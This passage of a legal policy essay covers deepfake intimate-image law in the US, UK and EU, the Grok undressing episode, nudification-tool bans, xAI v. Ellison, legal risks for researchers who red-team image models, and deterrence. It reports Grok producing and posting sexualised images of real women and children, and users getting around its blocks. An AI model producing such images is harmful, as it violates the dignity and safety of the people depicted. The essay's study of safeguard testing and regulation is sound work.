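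- a physical or electronic signature;
- enough information for the platform to find the image;
- a brief statement that the person believes in good faith that the image is not consensual, with any relevant information; and
- contact details.

The platform must then remove the image as soon as possible, and within 48 hours. It must also make reasonable efforts to find and remove "any known identical copies". A cropped repost is arguably a different image, which would need a new report. Dupree, Hanlon and Laub (2026), in *The TAKE IT DOWN Act Is Now in Full Effect*, advise platforms to consider hashing, which gives each reported image a digital fingerprint so software can block it if someone uploads it again.

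The removal duty has a much lower threshold than the criminal offence. The woman need not show that anyone meant to harm her or that she suffered. In case A, the classmate could demand removal of the fake nude as soon as she heard about it, whatever the student intended. It is less clear whether the duty covers the group chat, because it applies only to services open to the public. Dupree and colleagues note that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the duty, has not yet clarified its outer limits. In case B, the man has published nothing, so there is nothing to report.

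A platform is not liable for taking down a lawful image if it acted in good faith and the circumstances made the image look unlawful. If a platform fails to comply reasonably with a valid request, the FTC can seek a civil penalty of up to $53,088 per violation. The Act also gives the FTC power over non-profits, which are normally outside its jurisdiction, but does not give the person depicted a right to sue the platform.

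The week before enforcement began, FTC chair Andrew Ferguson wrote to companies explaining how the agency would police the rules, CyberScoop reported. The FTC's *Take It Down Act enforcement starts now* (2026) suggests that platforms give each removal request a tracking number and directs victims to a website for complaints about platforms. The FTC sent warning letters to 12 companies offering nudification tools because they appeared to have no process for requesting removal. According to the FTC's template, the letters are not a formal finding of a violation.

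No penalty has been widely reported in the first six months, and there seem to be no public figures on how many requests platforms receive or how many they meet in time. The warning letters show the limits of a notice rule, because a woman cannot report a picture that a nudification tool has sent only to one man's phone. The government may do better to seize the web address of a site that exists to publish fakes.

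### Will platforms remove too much?

Platforms have a strong financial reason to grant every removal request. Suppose an image is worth ten dollars to a platform and the FTC penalises one in a hundred missed requests. Ignoring a genuine request then costs about $531 on average, so the platform loses money by refusing any request with more than a 2% chance of being genuine. Both inputs are invented, but the platform would still remove almost everything if penalties were much rarer or images worth much more.

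Unlike American copyright law, the Act has no penalty for false reports and no procedure for the person who posted the image to object. The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which had campaigned for years for criminal laws against such images, warned that the removal provision was highly susceptible to misuse. President Trump told Congress in March 2025 that he would use the bill for himself because, he said, nobody was treated worse online than he was.

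Lawful nudity is more likely than political satire to be wrongly removed, because a reviewer cannot tell from the content whether the person consented. A rival could pose as an adult performer and report her videos, or a performer could report a film that she had agreed to. By contrast, a reviewer can immediately reject a report against the cloned-voice advertisement in case C, because nothing in it is intimate. Nobody seems to have published a count of false reports under the Act, so the risk to lawful content is plausible but unmeasured.

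Supporters can reply that a platform can restore a lawful picture, but nobody can recall a fake that has already spread. They also have reason to be wary of copying the copyright procedure, which lets a person who objects to a removal get the material restored within about two weeks unless the complainant goes to court. With intimate images, an abuser could use that procedure to force his victim to either sue him or see the picture return. A penalty for knowingly false reports would be easier to defend and would not slow down genuine requests.

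The best evidence that platforms need a legal duty comes from a 2024 audit that predates the Act. University of Michigan researchers led by Li Qiwei made 50 nude images of people who did not exist and posted them on X, then reported half as copyright infringements and half under X's own policy on nonconsensual nudity.

| Type of report | Images reported | Removed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | 25 | 25 | Within 25 hours |
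| Nonconsensual nudity | 25 | 0 | Still up after three weeks |

Copyright claims fall outside Section 230, and a host that ignores them can lose its protection from copyright lawsuits. X faced no comparable risk over the abuse reports. The test was small and covered one platform, but the true removal rate for the abuse reports was probably below about 12%, even allowing for chance.

The audit also gives critics some support. X granted all 25 of the researchers' copyright claims, though the claims were doubtful because the US Copyright Office does not recognise copyright in pictures that AI generates without enough human authorship. No one seems to have published a comparable test since the 48-hour duty began.

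### Proportionate steps in the UK

The UK's Online Safety Act gives platforms duties that apply before anyone reports an image. According to *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), by the communications regulator Ofcom, platforms must assess the risk of illegal content and take proportionate measures to stop people encountering the most serious kinds, which include intimate image abuse. They must also minimise the time such content stays online and take it down swiftly once they know about it.

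The criminal threshold also affects these duties, because a platform must treat a post as illegal if it has reasonable grounds to infer every part of an offence, including the mental element. Under section 33, a moderator would have needed some sign that the poster meant to distress the woman in the picture. Under the base offence in section 66B, the main question is consent. Dropping the requirement of intent to distress may therefore help platforms remove posts more than it has helped bring charges, since moderators, unlike the police, cannot interview the poster or search his phone.

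Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. A court can also order internet providers to block a site, or payment firms and advertisers to stop doing business with it. Ofcom's head of online safety told a House of Lords committee in a letter, *Online Safety Act* (Griffiths, 2026), that these powers are hard to use. Ofcom can apply for a court order only while a breach continues, and an unpaid fine is not sufficient grounds. Fines are also difficult to collect from foreign sites with no assets in the UK.

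Ministers have also adopted a fixed deadline. Jones, describing the plan while the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* was still a bill, reported that platforms would have 48 hours to remove an intimate image once someone had identified it, and that senior executives might be held responsible for missed deadlines. In September 2026 Ofcom (2026) separately warned technology firms that they had only weeks left to introduce measures to stop illegal intimate images and deepfakes from spreading. A deadline and a duty of prevention complement each other, because a platform that removes every reported image within 48 hours may still be doing nothing to stop the next one.

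### The EU and *Russmedia*

Under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), a host can be liable for a user's illegal post only if it knows about the post and doesn't act quickly. A precise report counts as knowledge if a careful reviewer could see that the post was illegal without detailed legal analysis. This test is harder to meet for a nude image than for a bomb threat, because the image's illegality depends on consent. The DSA has safeguards that the American Act lacks. Platforms must tell users why they removed a post. All but the smallest firms must let users complain and must suspend people who frequently send plainly unfounded reports. The largest platforms must also assess and reduce the risks that their services create.

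In *Russmedia* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union imposed a much stricter rule under data protection law. In 2018 someone posted an advertisement that falsely offered a woman's sexual services, with her photographs and phone number, on Russmedia's Romanian classifieds site. Russmedia removed it within an hour of her complaint, which would have satisfied a notice rule, but other sites had already copied it.

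The Court held that the company was responsible, along with the advertiser, for the personal data in the advertisement. Before publication, it should have identified advertisements containing sensitive data, such as information about someone's sex life. It should then have checked that the advertiser was the person shown or had that person's explicit consent, and refused to publish if neither was true. The company could not rely on the DSA's predecessor, which contained the same protection for hosts.

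If the same rule covers social networks, they would have to check consent before publishing any sexual image of a real person, which goes further than any of the four rules in the table. But the Court relied partly on Russmedia's terms, which let the company reuse advertisements for its own purposes, and it is unsettled how far the ruling extends beyond classified advertisements. A general duty to check uploads would also be hard to reconcile with the DSA's ban on requiring platforms to monitor everything.

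### Grok

In these disputes a user supplied the material and a company carried it, but in late December 2025 a company's own software, the chatbot Grok, began producing sexual fakes on a huge scale. Grok is made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and built into X. Users could ask it to alter a photograph that someone else had posted, and it published the result on X.

Hendrix (2026), in *Breaking Down a Class Action Lawsuit Filed Over Grok Undressing Controversy*, describes a South Carolina woman who posted a photograph of herself fully clothed on 2 January. The next day she found that Grok had publicly posted a version showing her in a revealing bikini. Other users had Grok undress children or show them in sexual positions, according to Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*.

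The New York Times estimated that at least 1.8 million of the 4.4 million images Grok posted in nine days were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that also counted images of men and children, estimated about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days. About 23,000 of them appeared to show children. Vergnolle gives 23,000 as a minimum for child sexual abuse material, but the group extrapolated that figure from a sample, and not every sexualised picture of a child meets the legal definition.

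X first blamed its users, warning in a statement reprinted in Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face consequences. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. By 15 January, X had told Ofcom (2026) that it had stopped the Grok account from creating intimate images of people. Reuters found that Grok still produced sexualised images even when users said the subjects had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).

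| Case | Began | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ofcom, under the Online Safety Act | 12 January | Open, with no finding on illegal content |
| Class action against xAI in California | 23 January | Continuing |
| European Commission, under the DSA | 26 January | Open |
| UK Information Commissioner, on personal data | 3 February | No reported outcome |
| Ireland's Data Protection Commission, on personal data | 17 February | No reported outcome |

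According to a timeline by Digital Policy Alert, Ofcom tested X and Grok with its own accounts in February and March. It found that accounts without age checks could sometimes reach pornography on X, and the company fixed the fault. In October Ofcom narrowed the case to illegal content and complaints procedures, and said it hoped to publish an update before the end of the year.

Bellissens (2026) explains in *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance* that the Commission's case concerns whether X assessed and reduced the risks of its service. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok, and that one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". A regulator can use those reports without proving what anyone at X intended. But after almost a year, none of the public investigations has led to a reported penalty over the images.

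The Take It Down Act would have been little help to the woman in the bikini picture, even if the removal duty had been in force in January, because its definition of an intimate image requires uncovered private parts or sexual conduct. English law also covers images of people wearing only underwear, though a court would have to decide whether a bikini counts as underwear.

### Can the maker of an image claim a host's protection?

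Whether Section 230 protects xAI depends on who provided the picture. The statute defines a provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. The user supplied a photograph and an instruction, so xAI can argue that Grok is a tool carrying out the user's idea. But the original photograph showed a clothed woman, and Grok generated the body that made the picture objectionable. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), a federal appeals court held that a website loses protection if it contributes materially to what makes content unlawful. Under that test, xAI's claim to be a mere host looks weak, especially where Grok's own account posted the picture.

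If a user instead makes a fake in the separate Grok app and uploads it to X, X is hosting a user's post, and Section 230 should protect X from a state-law claim. The same company could therefore be the host of one copy of a picture and the producer of another.

Courts have not yet settled when a platform becomes liable. Three Tennessee teenagers have sued xAI over sexual images of them as children, and Miller (2026), in *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors*, thinks the case could test the limits of Section 230. A federal judge refused in September to pause the class action or move it to Texas, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*, but that ruling was not about Section 230. In July xAI sued a man for allegedly using Grok to make child sexual abuse material. *xAI's first lawsuit against a user* (Stanciuc, 2026) contrasts this suit with those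 that blame the company.

British law had the opposite gap, with duties for the host of an image but almost none for its producer. On 3 February Ofcom (2026) explained that it could investigate images shared on X but not the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service. The Online Safety Act mostly covers what users share with one another and what search services find, so a picture that a chatbot makes for one person generally falls outside it. According to Wiggin's *Intimate Image Abuse and AI Chatbots*, the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* now lets ministers make regulations to reduce the risks of illegal AI-generated content, and it creates new offences aimed at the tools themselves.

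Criminal law did not fill the gap. The offence of creating a fake came into force only on 6 February, after the worst of the episode. Mills & Reeve's *What does the law have to say about Grok* (2026) points out that the offence also leaves open whether the user or the company "created" the picture. The law firm thinks a user who did not create it would still be guilty of requesting it, but a prompt to a chatbot is probably not a request under section 66F. Prosecutors would also struggle to show that xAI intentionally created an intimate image of a particular woman, since its staff had probably never heard of her.

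If xAI lost the protection of Section 230, the plaintiffs would still have to prove that it broke some other law. Ashley St. Clair, a writer who says that Grok made sexual images of her, argues that the chatbot is a defective product. That claim can succeed without proof that anyone at the company intended the harm or knew of it. A court would have to decide whether software that digitally undresses strangers on request is defective or is working as designed.

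## Toolmakers, and the researchers who test their tools

St. Clair's defective-product claim relies on existing law, but in 2026 legislators in London and Minnesota wrote rules for nudification tools themselves, software that turns an ordinary photograph of a person into a fake nude or sexual image. Neither law requires proof that the toolmaker meant harm or knew about a particular picture. In England a toolmaker can avoid conviction by proving that it took all reasonable steps to prevent abuse, but Minnesota's law has no such defence. The difference matters most to companies that make general-purpose image models and to researchers who try to make those models produce harmful output.

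### The reasonable-person test in section 66I

Section 66I of the Sexual Offences Act 2003, which Parliament added through the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, came into force on 29 June 2026. Hanson and Levitt (2026), in *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies*, called the proposal a ban on nudification tools, but its wording is wider. It is an offence to make or adapt a "thing" to generate purported intimate images, or to supply or offer to supply one. The thing can be a program, a file or an online service, and need only help someone create such images.

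The test is whether a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think the accused made or supplied the thing for that use, whatever the accused's own purpose. These circumstances presumably include its name, advertising, default settings and what most customers do with it. A developer who sincerely thinks of an app as a fashion tool could therefore be guilty if its adverts show women's clothes being removed.

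The Home Office and Ministry of Justice's human rights memorandum, *Crime and Policing Bill* (2026), calls this a strict liability offence, which is right in that prosecutors need not prove what the accused thought. But they must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the accused made or supplied the tool and that a reasonable person would see it as meant for making fakes. The second requirement makes the offence narrower than a ban on any software that can produce a fake nude.

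Consent is relevant only to the defence, under which an accused person avoids conviction by proving that they took all reasonable steps to prevent anyone from using the thing to make purported intimate images without the depicted person's consent. The departments justify placing this burden on the accused on the grounds that toolmakers know what steps they took, and that requiring prosecutors to disprove the defence would significantly limit prosecutions. Both points are fair, but "all reasonable steps" is a demanding standard. After an incident, a prosecutor can nearly always suggest one more filter that the toolmaker could have installed, and a lone programmer is less likely than a company to have records showing why that filter seemed unnecessary.

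The maximum sentence is three years, and an offender who receives at least 12 months in prison must register with the police as a sex offender. The Crown Court can try the offence, so the six-month deadline that hampers prosecutions for the base sharing offence does not apply. If a company is guilty, section 66L also makes a director or manager guilty if they consented to the offence or connived at it, meaning they knew about it and let it happen. An executive therefore has more protection than the company.

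Section 66K protects internet providers that merely carry data. It also protects a host that stores a generator uploaded by a user, as long as the host did not know what it was and removed it promptly on finding out. The EU's Digital Services Act applies the same knowledge rule to platforms.

The offence covers British companies wherever they act, but many nudification apps come from developers abroad. The Home Office published its police guidance on the offence, *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026), in October, more than three months after the law took effect. No prosecutions seem to have been widely reported so far.

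### Minnesota's ban

Minnesota's law began with a group of women who discovered that a man they had trusted for years had made sexual fakes of them. According to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026), one of them, Jessica Guistolise, told legislators that he had used a family photograph from her private Facebook account and done the same to more than 80 other women. Another, Megan Hurley, missed two months of work while she recovered and helped identify and notify the others. Legislators voted 197 to 1 for the bill, and it took effect on 1 August 2026.

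The Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606* prohibits anyone who owns or controls a website, app, program or other service from allowing users to access, download or use it to "nudify" an image. Nudifying means altering or generating an image to show an intimate part of an identifiable person that the original did not show, so realistically that a reasonable person would believe the body part belongs to the person depicted. The law also prohibits advertising such a service.

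The state's attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use. The person depicted can sue for up to three times their actual losses, plus punitive damages.

The Act does not mention consent, the toolmaker's knowledge or safeguards, so a toolmaker is liable even if the woman in the picture asked for it, nobody at the company knew about it, and the company's filters stopped every other attempt that year. The closest thing to a mental element is the verb "allow". A company could argue that it does not allow what it forbids and tries to block, but the state's lawyers did not suggest that reading when xAI complained of strict liability.

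The Act exempts only tools that require "technical skill", which it defines as substantial individual skill and judgment by a human in controlling the output. This protects ordinary photo-editing software but not a service that needs only a short typed request.

The Act also covers some pictures without nudity, because the state's criminal code counts the groin and inner thigh as intimate parts. The state's lawyers told the court that the ban would apply to a fake that put a fully clothed person in a Speedo. A woman whom a chatbot had put in a bikini would therefore have a much better claim under this Act than under the federal Take It Down Act.

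### The EU ban

The EU has put its rule in the AI Act, its general law on AI. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and national governments agreed to add a ban on AI systems that make sexual or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, and gave companies until 2 December to comply. The deal covered systems sold for that purpose and systems sold without reasonable safety measures against it. If that timetable held, the ban took effect only days ago.

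Consent and safeguards both matter under that deal, so Europe's approach is much closer to section 66I than to Minnesota's approach. A company that breaks one of the AI Act's bans can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

### Five tools under both laws

| Tool | Section 66I | Minnesota |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose image service with good filters | Probably no offence | Liable for each realistic fake that gets through |
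| General-purpose service with a sexual mode and weak filters | Possibly guilty | Liable |
| Open-weight model | Original developer probably not guilty, but someone who adapts it to make nudes probably is | Unclear |
| Single-purpose nudification app | Guilty | Liable |
| App that undresses only its own verified user | Possibly has a defence | Liable |

People use general-purpose image services to make birthday cards, product photographs and, occasionally, fake nudes, so a reasonable person would not normally say that a company supplied such a service for making nudes. That could change if the company advertised a sexual mode, or kept the service running unchanged after learning that users were making fake nudes of strangers on a large scale. Minnesota's lawyers mention that SpaceX, xAI's parent company, listed Grok's "Spicy" mode as a risk when it sold shares to the public. An English prosecutor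 could use such a disclosure as evidence of the circumstances.

Even a very good filter gives a company little protection from liability in Minnesota. Suppose users try a million times in a year to nudify real people and the filter stops 99.99% of the attempts. The remaining 100 pictures would expose the company to penalties of up to $50 million. If the filter stopped 99.9%, the maximum would be $500 million. The number of attempts is invented and a court could impose far less, but the example illustrates both sides of the argument about strict liability. Supporters can say that it gives a company a legal reason to keep improving its safeguards, whereas a company in England has none once its steps are reasonable. Opponents can say that the cheapest way to comply is to withdraw image editing altogether, including for people who want to restore an old family photograph.

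Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and run it on their own computer. The developer cannot watch what users do or withdraw the model later, and users can strip out its safeguards. Under section 66I the developer of a general model would probably escape liability because a reasonable person would not see the model as made for fakes. If prosecutors got past that point, the reasonable steps would have to be ones the developer took before release, such as removing sexual pictures from the training data. Someone who trains the model further on nudes and posts the result on a forum has adapted and supplied a generator.

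Minnesota's Act fits open models badly. A developer may still own the software, but it is unclear whether the developer "controls" a copy running on a stranger's laptop. The technical-skill exemption may not protect a developer who claims it on the ground that installing such a model takes some expertise. The exemption requires skill in controlling the picture, and once the model is running, the user may only have to type a sentence.

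Single-purpose apps are the easy case. The state's lawyers quote testimony that such apps use slogans like "Undress Any Girl You Want", which would satisfy any reasonable-person test and defeat any claim to have taken reasonable steps. Consent makes a difference only for an unusual kind of app that checks by live video that the user is the person in the photograph. Its developer might prove the English defence, but would be liable in Minnesota for every picture.

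### *xAI v. Ellison*

xAI sued Minnesota's attorney general, Keith Ellison, on 27 July 2026, five days before the Act took effect, and asked for emergency relief two days later. It argued that the Act violates the First Amendment. The company did not defend nudification, which it says it already forbids. It objected to liability for the cases in which its precautions fail, and to the range of lawful pictures that the Act covers.

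| xAI's objection | The state's answer |
|---|---|
| The Act covers pictures without nudity | The harm lies in showing a body part that the person had chosen to cover |
| It has no exception for politics, science, medicine or art | People can make such pictures with other tools |
| It covers consenting adults | They can take a real nude photograph |
| It requires no mental element | xAI knows what its tool produces and has not stopped it |
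| Existing laws on sharing fakes are enough | Those laws apply only once a fake exists, and more than half of victims do not know who made it |

The state also made two threshold arguments. One was that xAI could not rely on its users' free-speech rights, because the company bans and even sues users who do what the Act forbids. The other was that the Act regulates a tool, not speech. The state's lawyers compared nudification software to lock picks, whose sale is not expression even if a burglar uses them to steal books. If they are right, the Act needs to pass intermediate scrutiny at most.

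The lock-pick comparison is weaker than it looks, because a court has to look at what the finished picture shows to decide whether xAI has broken the Act. The state's position that users create the pictures could also hurt the state later by helping xAI claim protection under Section 230. The Act preserves that protection, but xAI's case so far rests on the First Amendment alone, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*.

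The state's lawyers gave two answers on satire that are hard to reconcile. When xAI gave the example of a picture of a male politician as a shirtless strongman, the lawyers replied that a satirist could make it in Photoshop, which suggests that the Act covers the AI version. They then argued that the Act exempts all parody because a reasonable viewer would not believe it. But a satirical picture can be realistic, and viewers who see it out of context may believe it, as happened with the Harris video.

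xAI's best argument concerns the missing mental element. In *Smith v. California* (1959), the US Supreme Court struck down a city ordinance that punished booksellers for stocking obscene books even if they did not know what was in them, because cautious sellers would have stocked only books they had inspected. The Court has also barred states from imposing liability without fault for defamation. Minnesota can reply that a bookseller does not write the books, whereas Grok draws the picture. The figures in xAI's own complaint help the state here. xAI reported suspending 50,000 accounts in 2026 and sending 70,000 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which takes such reports in the US. These numbers could show a company working hard to stop abuse, or a company that knows its tool attracts it.

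The US Justice Department filed a statement in the case on 18 August. Constantin (2026) reports that the department took no side on the injunction, although the article's headline, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*, suggests otherwise. The department argued that the Minnesota law went further than federal law and warned that heavy state rules could slow the AI industry.

Judge Donovan Frank twice refused to block Minnesota's nudification ban, without deciding the free-speech question. On 31 July he denied xAI an emergency order because it had waited nearly three months after the governor signed the bill. On 4 September he denied a preliminary injunction, which would have blocked enforcement during the lawsuit. A company asking for one must show that it faces harm that money cannot later repair, and Frank thought a company that genuinely feared such harm would have sued sooner.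 He also found that the balance of harms and the public interest "tips steeply in favor of the State", as quoted in the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026). The law had already led to changes in Grok in Minnesota before the September ruling, according to Ticong (2026), in *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok*.

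xAI appealed the same day. Frank then refused to suspend the law during the appeal, as Miller (2026), in *xAI loses bid to freeze Minnesota AI 'nudify' law during appeal*, reported on 9 September. On 2 October the Eighth Circuit granted the injunction that he had refused. Its order was one sentence long and gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026).

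The court did not explain its order, so the order is only weak evidence of the judges' reasons. Courts usually consider who is likely to win before pausing a law, so the judges may doubt that the Act is constitutional. They may instead have disagreed with Frank about the delay. In February the same court had refused to suspend Minnesota's election-deepfake law for a plaintiff who waited 16 months, and xAI had waited less than three months.

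The pause may also be narrower than it sounds. The Reuters report, published as MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026), describes the whole law as on hold. But according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), xAI had asked Frank to bar enforcement against itself, so the pause may not protect other companies. The only defendant is the attorney general, so the pause probably does not stop a woman from suing under the Act herself.

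The appeal was still pending on 4 November, when Kosseff (2026) suggested in *Musk's Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI's First Amendment* that it might settle what state of mind AI companies must have to be liable. If the Act fails on that point, Minnesota could fix it by adding a reasonable-steps defence like the one in section 66I. Legislators could meet the remaining objection, about consenting adults, with one more clause.

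### Case D in England

If the image model in case D blocks the researcher's prompts for fake nudes of real people, the researcher has probably committed no offence. If the model generates the images, the researcher has created purported intimate images without consent, which is an offence under section 66E. The researcher may have hoped the model would block the prompts, but could hardly call the images accidental after requesting them. The researcher would therefore have to prove a reasonable excuse. Measuring safeguards is a much better excuse than most, although no widely reported case has tested it.

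Typing prompts into somebody else's model does not break section 66I, because the researcher neither makes nor supplies the tool. Two common kinds of safety research come closer to breaking it. Testers of open-weight models often retrain a copy to find out how easily a user could remove its safeguards, and that is "adapting" a thing. Other researchers publish the prompts that got past a filter, and a list of working prompts is "information in electronic form" that could help someone create fakes. A reasonable person would probably not think that a list in a paper written for engineers was meant for that use, but might if the same list appeared on a forum for sharing nudes.

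Section 66J offers three defences to a charge under section 66I. The accused must prove that they acted for the prevention, detection or investigation of crime, for the work of the security services, or for the online safety work of the regulator Ofcom.

| Tester | Crime prevention | Ofcom's work | Reasonable steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic working alone | Arguable | No | Only if the tool is secure and the people depicted consent |
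| Academic helping Ofcom | Arguable | Yes | Seldom needed |
| Company's own safety staff | Arguable | Only when helping Ofcom | Yes, and the testing is itself one of the steps |

The crime-prevention defence is open to anyone, not just the police. The older defence for making indecent images of children requires that making the image was "necessary" to prevent crime, but section 66J does not contain that word. An academic can therefore argue that finding weaknesses helps companies stop users from committing offences. A prosecutor could answer that the academic's purpose was to publish a paper and that any reduction in crime would be a side effect. The academic's argument is stronger if they reported the weakness to the company before publishing.

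The reasonable-steps defence is an awkward fit for a tester who retrains a model to make fakes of people who have not consented. Keeping the model offline stops others from misusing it, but the tester is still doing what the steps are supposed to prevent. The defence is much stronger if every test image depicts a consenting volunteer. Reuters tested Grok this way, using its reporters' photographs of themselves and one another. Tests on volunteers cannot answer every question, because a filter may treat a famous actress differently from a reporter.

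Surprisingly, section 66J applies only to charges under section 66I, so it does not help someone charged with the separate offence of creating a fake. An Ofcom investigator who tests a nudification app on a photograph of an unsuspecting person would need to prove a reasonable excuse, like everyone else. A court would surely accept the investigator's excuse, but it might not accept one from a student with no supervisor.

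Section 66I gives companies a strong reason to test their filters, because a company can hardly prove that it took all reasonable steps if it never checked whether they worked. But an employee who runs those tests with pictures of real people must rely on the undefined excuse in section 66E.

### Child-abuse image generators and authorised testers

The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* treats tools for making child abuse images more severely. Its new section 46A makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply anything made or adapted to create such images, with a maximum sentence of five years. The offence had not come into force by July 2026.

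Unlike section 66I, it covers possession of the tool, so a researcher who downloads one to study it could be guilty without running it. It also lacks section 66I's reasonable-steps defence. Someone accused of possession can prove that the file arrived unrequested and that they did not keep it for an unreasonable time, or that they did not know what it was and had no cause to suspect. Neither defence helps a researcher who deliberately obtained the tool. The defences for crime prevention, the security services and Ofcom are the same as in section 66J.

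Testers risk prosecution for making illegal images as well as for having the tool. In November 2025, ministers therefore announced a power to authorise AI developers and child-protection bodies, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, to test whether models can produce child abuse images. They said the arrangement would also cover extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent. Authorised testers would not have to rely on a jury accepting their excuse, but the power would not protect other researchers.

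### Testers in the United States

The researcher in the American version of case D is fairly safe under federal law if the people depicted are adults. The Take It Down Act's criminal offences cover publishing a fake or threatening to publish one, and a researcher who deletes the results has done neither. State law can be stricter. Florida's offence of generating a sexual fake, for example, covers the researcher on its face unless an exemption applies.

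Minnesota's Act mostly puts the risk on the toolmaker. If a researcher gets a chatbot to produce a realistic fake nude, the company could owe up to $500,000 for that one test. Even a company that welcomes outside criticism would have reason to ban such tests, at least for Minnesota users. A university laboratory that runs an image model for its own staff might itself be a person who "controls" a service. The Act has no scientific exception. The state's answer is that people can make the same picture another way, but using Photoshop would not show a researcher whether an AI tool produces fake nudes.

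Tests involving children carry much more legal risk. Federal law bans producing or possessing realistic computer-generated sexual images of children and has no exception for safety testing. A narrow defence to possession covers someone who had fewer than three images and promptly destroyed them or reported them to the police, but it is little use to a tester who needs hundreds of attempts. The *Anderegg* ruling does not help much either, because it concerns possession at home of pictures that show no real child. One workaround is to test separately whether a model will produce sexual images of adults and ordinary images of children, and infer whether it could combine them. This gives some warning but does not show whether the filters would stop the combination.

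Companies can also act against testers. xAI has begun to sue users who allegedly got around Grok's blocks to make sexual images of people without their consent, and a tester's prompts may look the same as those users' prompts. In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that AI companies promise not to sue good-faith testers or close their accounts. Such a promise could not stop a state prosecutor from charging a tester.

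### Would a research exemption become a pretext?

A research safe harbour would protect testers from liability if they follow set rules. The worry is that the man in case B, caught with a fake of his colleague, would say he had been testing the app.

In *Atkins v DPP* (2000), a Bristol academic said that he had child abuse images for research, and the English High Court considered when research is a legitimate reason to possess them. It told courts to be sceptical and to ask whether the accused was a genuine researcher who could not avoid having the material or someone using research as a cover. A research defence has therefore existed for decades for the most serious kind of image, and it has not made the offence unworkable.

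The man in case B would also do badly under almost any sensible set of conditions. A safe harbour could protect testers only if they:

- wrote down the question and method before starting;
- notified someone outside the project, such as an ethics committee or regulator;
- used consenting volunteers or invented people wherever the question allowed;
- deleted the pictures once they had recorded the result; and
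- reported serious weaknesses to the toolmaker.

A man who has kept a picture of his colleague and told nobody fails at least three of these. A more careful offender could invent a project, but he would have to do so in advance and show it to somebody. The remaining risk is a real researcher who gets personal gratification from the images. Deletion rules and limits on the number of images would reduce that risk.

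A safe harbour has drawbacks even if nobody abuses it. If Benn is right that a sexual fake is pornography of the person shown, an honest researcher who generates one still wrongs that person, and the file can leak from a university as easily as from a home computer. These are good reasons to insist on volunteers unless a test cannot work without real names, but weaker reasons to ban such tests altogether, because ordinary users will find the weaknesses that researchers don't test for.

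The main alternative is a list of authorised testers. A list is harder to abuse, but ministers or companies would choose who is on it, and those with most to lose from a bad result should not choose the testers. Much of what the public knows about Grok's output came from Reuters and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which no official had appointed. For child abuse images, a closed list still seems right, since even a successful test creates material that is illegal to possess, and researchers cannot use volunteers in place of children. For fakes of adults, conditions open to anyone would protect more of the useful research, and Parliament could add them to the reasonable excuse defence in section 66E when ministers report on how it is working.

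## What deters people from making and sharing fakes

Researchers who want to stay within the law will follow almost any clear rule. Legislators who widen an offence mostly hope to deter other people, such as the student in case A and the man in case B. Deterrence means preventing crime through fear of punishment. Criminologists break it down into certainty (how likely punishment is), speed (how soon it follows) and severity (how harsh it is). It makes sense to multiply the three, because a harsh sentence has no deterrent effect if it is never imposed.

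### Why certainty matters most

Tyler (2024) reviews the research and ranks the certainty of punishment as the most important deterrent, then its speed, then its severity. The criminologist Daniel Nagin goes a little further in *Deterrence* and argues that people are deterred by the certainty of getting caught, not the severity of the punishment. The National Institute of Justice, the US Justice Department's research agency, adopted the same view in *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016).

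Durlauf and Nagin define the expected sentence as the probability of punishment multiplied by the length of the sentence. A 10% chance of one month in prison and a 1% chance of ten months both come to about three days, so someone who cared only about the average would fear them equally, but people seem to fear the first more. One likely reason is that getting caught has consequences of its own. Police take the offender's phone, his partner finds out, and his employer may hear about it, whatever sentence he receives.

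Severity may still matter in some conditions. Paternoster and Iovanni discuss the hypothesis that harsher punishment deters only when punishment is already likely enough to make the threat credible. If that is right, Florida's five-year maximum for generating a sexual fake will do little to deter a man who is sure that nobody will look at his laptop.

### Four probabilities and a sentence

For someone who shares a fake, the expected penalty is:

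*chance of a report × chance that police identify the sharer × chance of a charge × chance of a conviction × sentence*

Each chance assumes that the step before it has happened. Suppose 1,000 people each share a sexual fake. Victims report 100 of them, police identify 50 of those, prosecutors charge 5 and courts convict 4, who each serve 100 days. These numbers are invented, but the shares identified and charged are fairly close to Refuge's figures for England and Wales. The expected penalty for each person who shares a fake is 0.4% of 100 days, or just under ten hours.

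| Change | People identified | People convicted | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 4 | 0.4 days |
| A lower threshold doubles the chance of a charge | 50 | 8 | 0.8 days |
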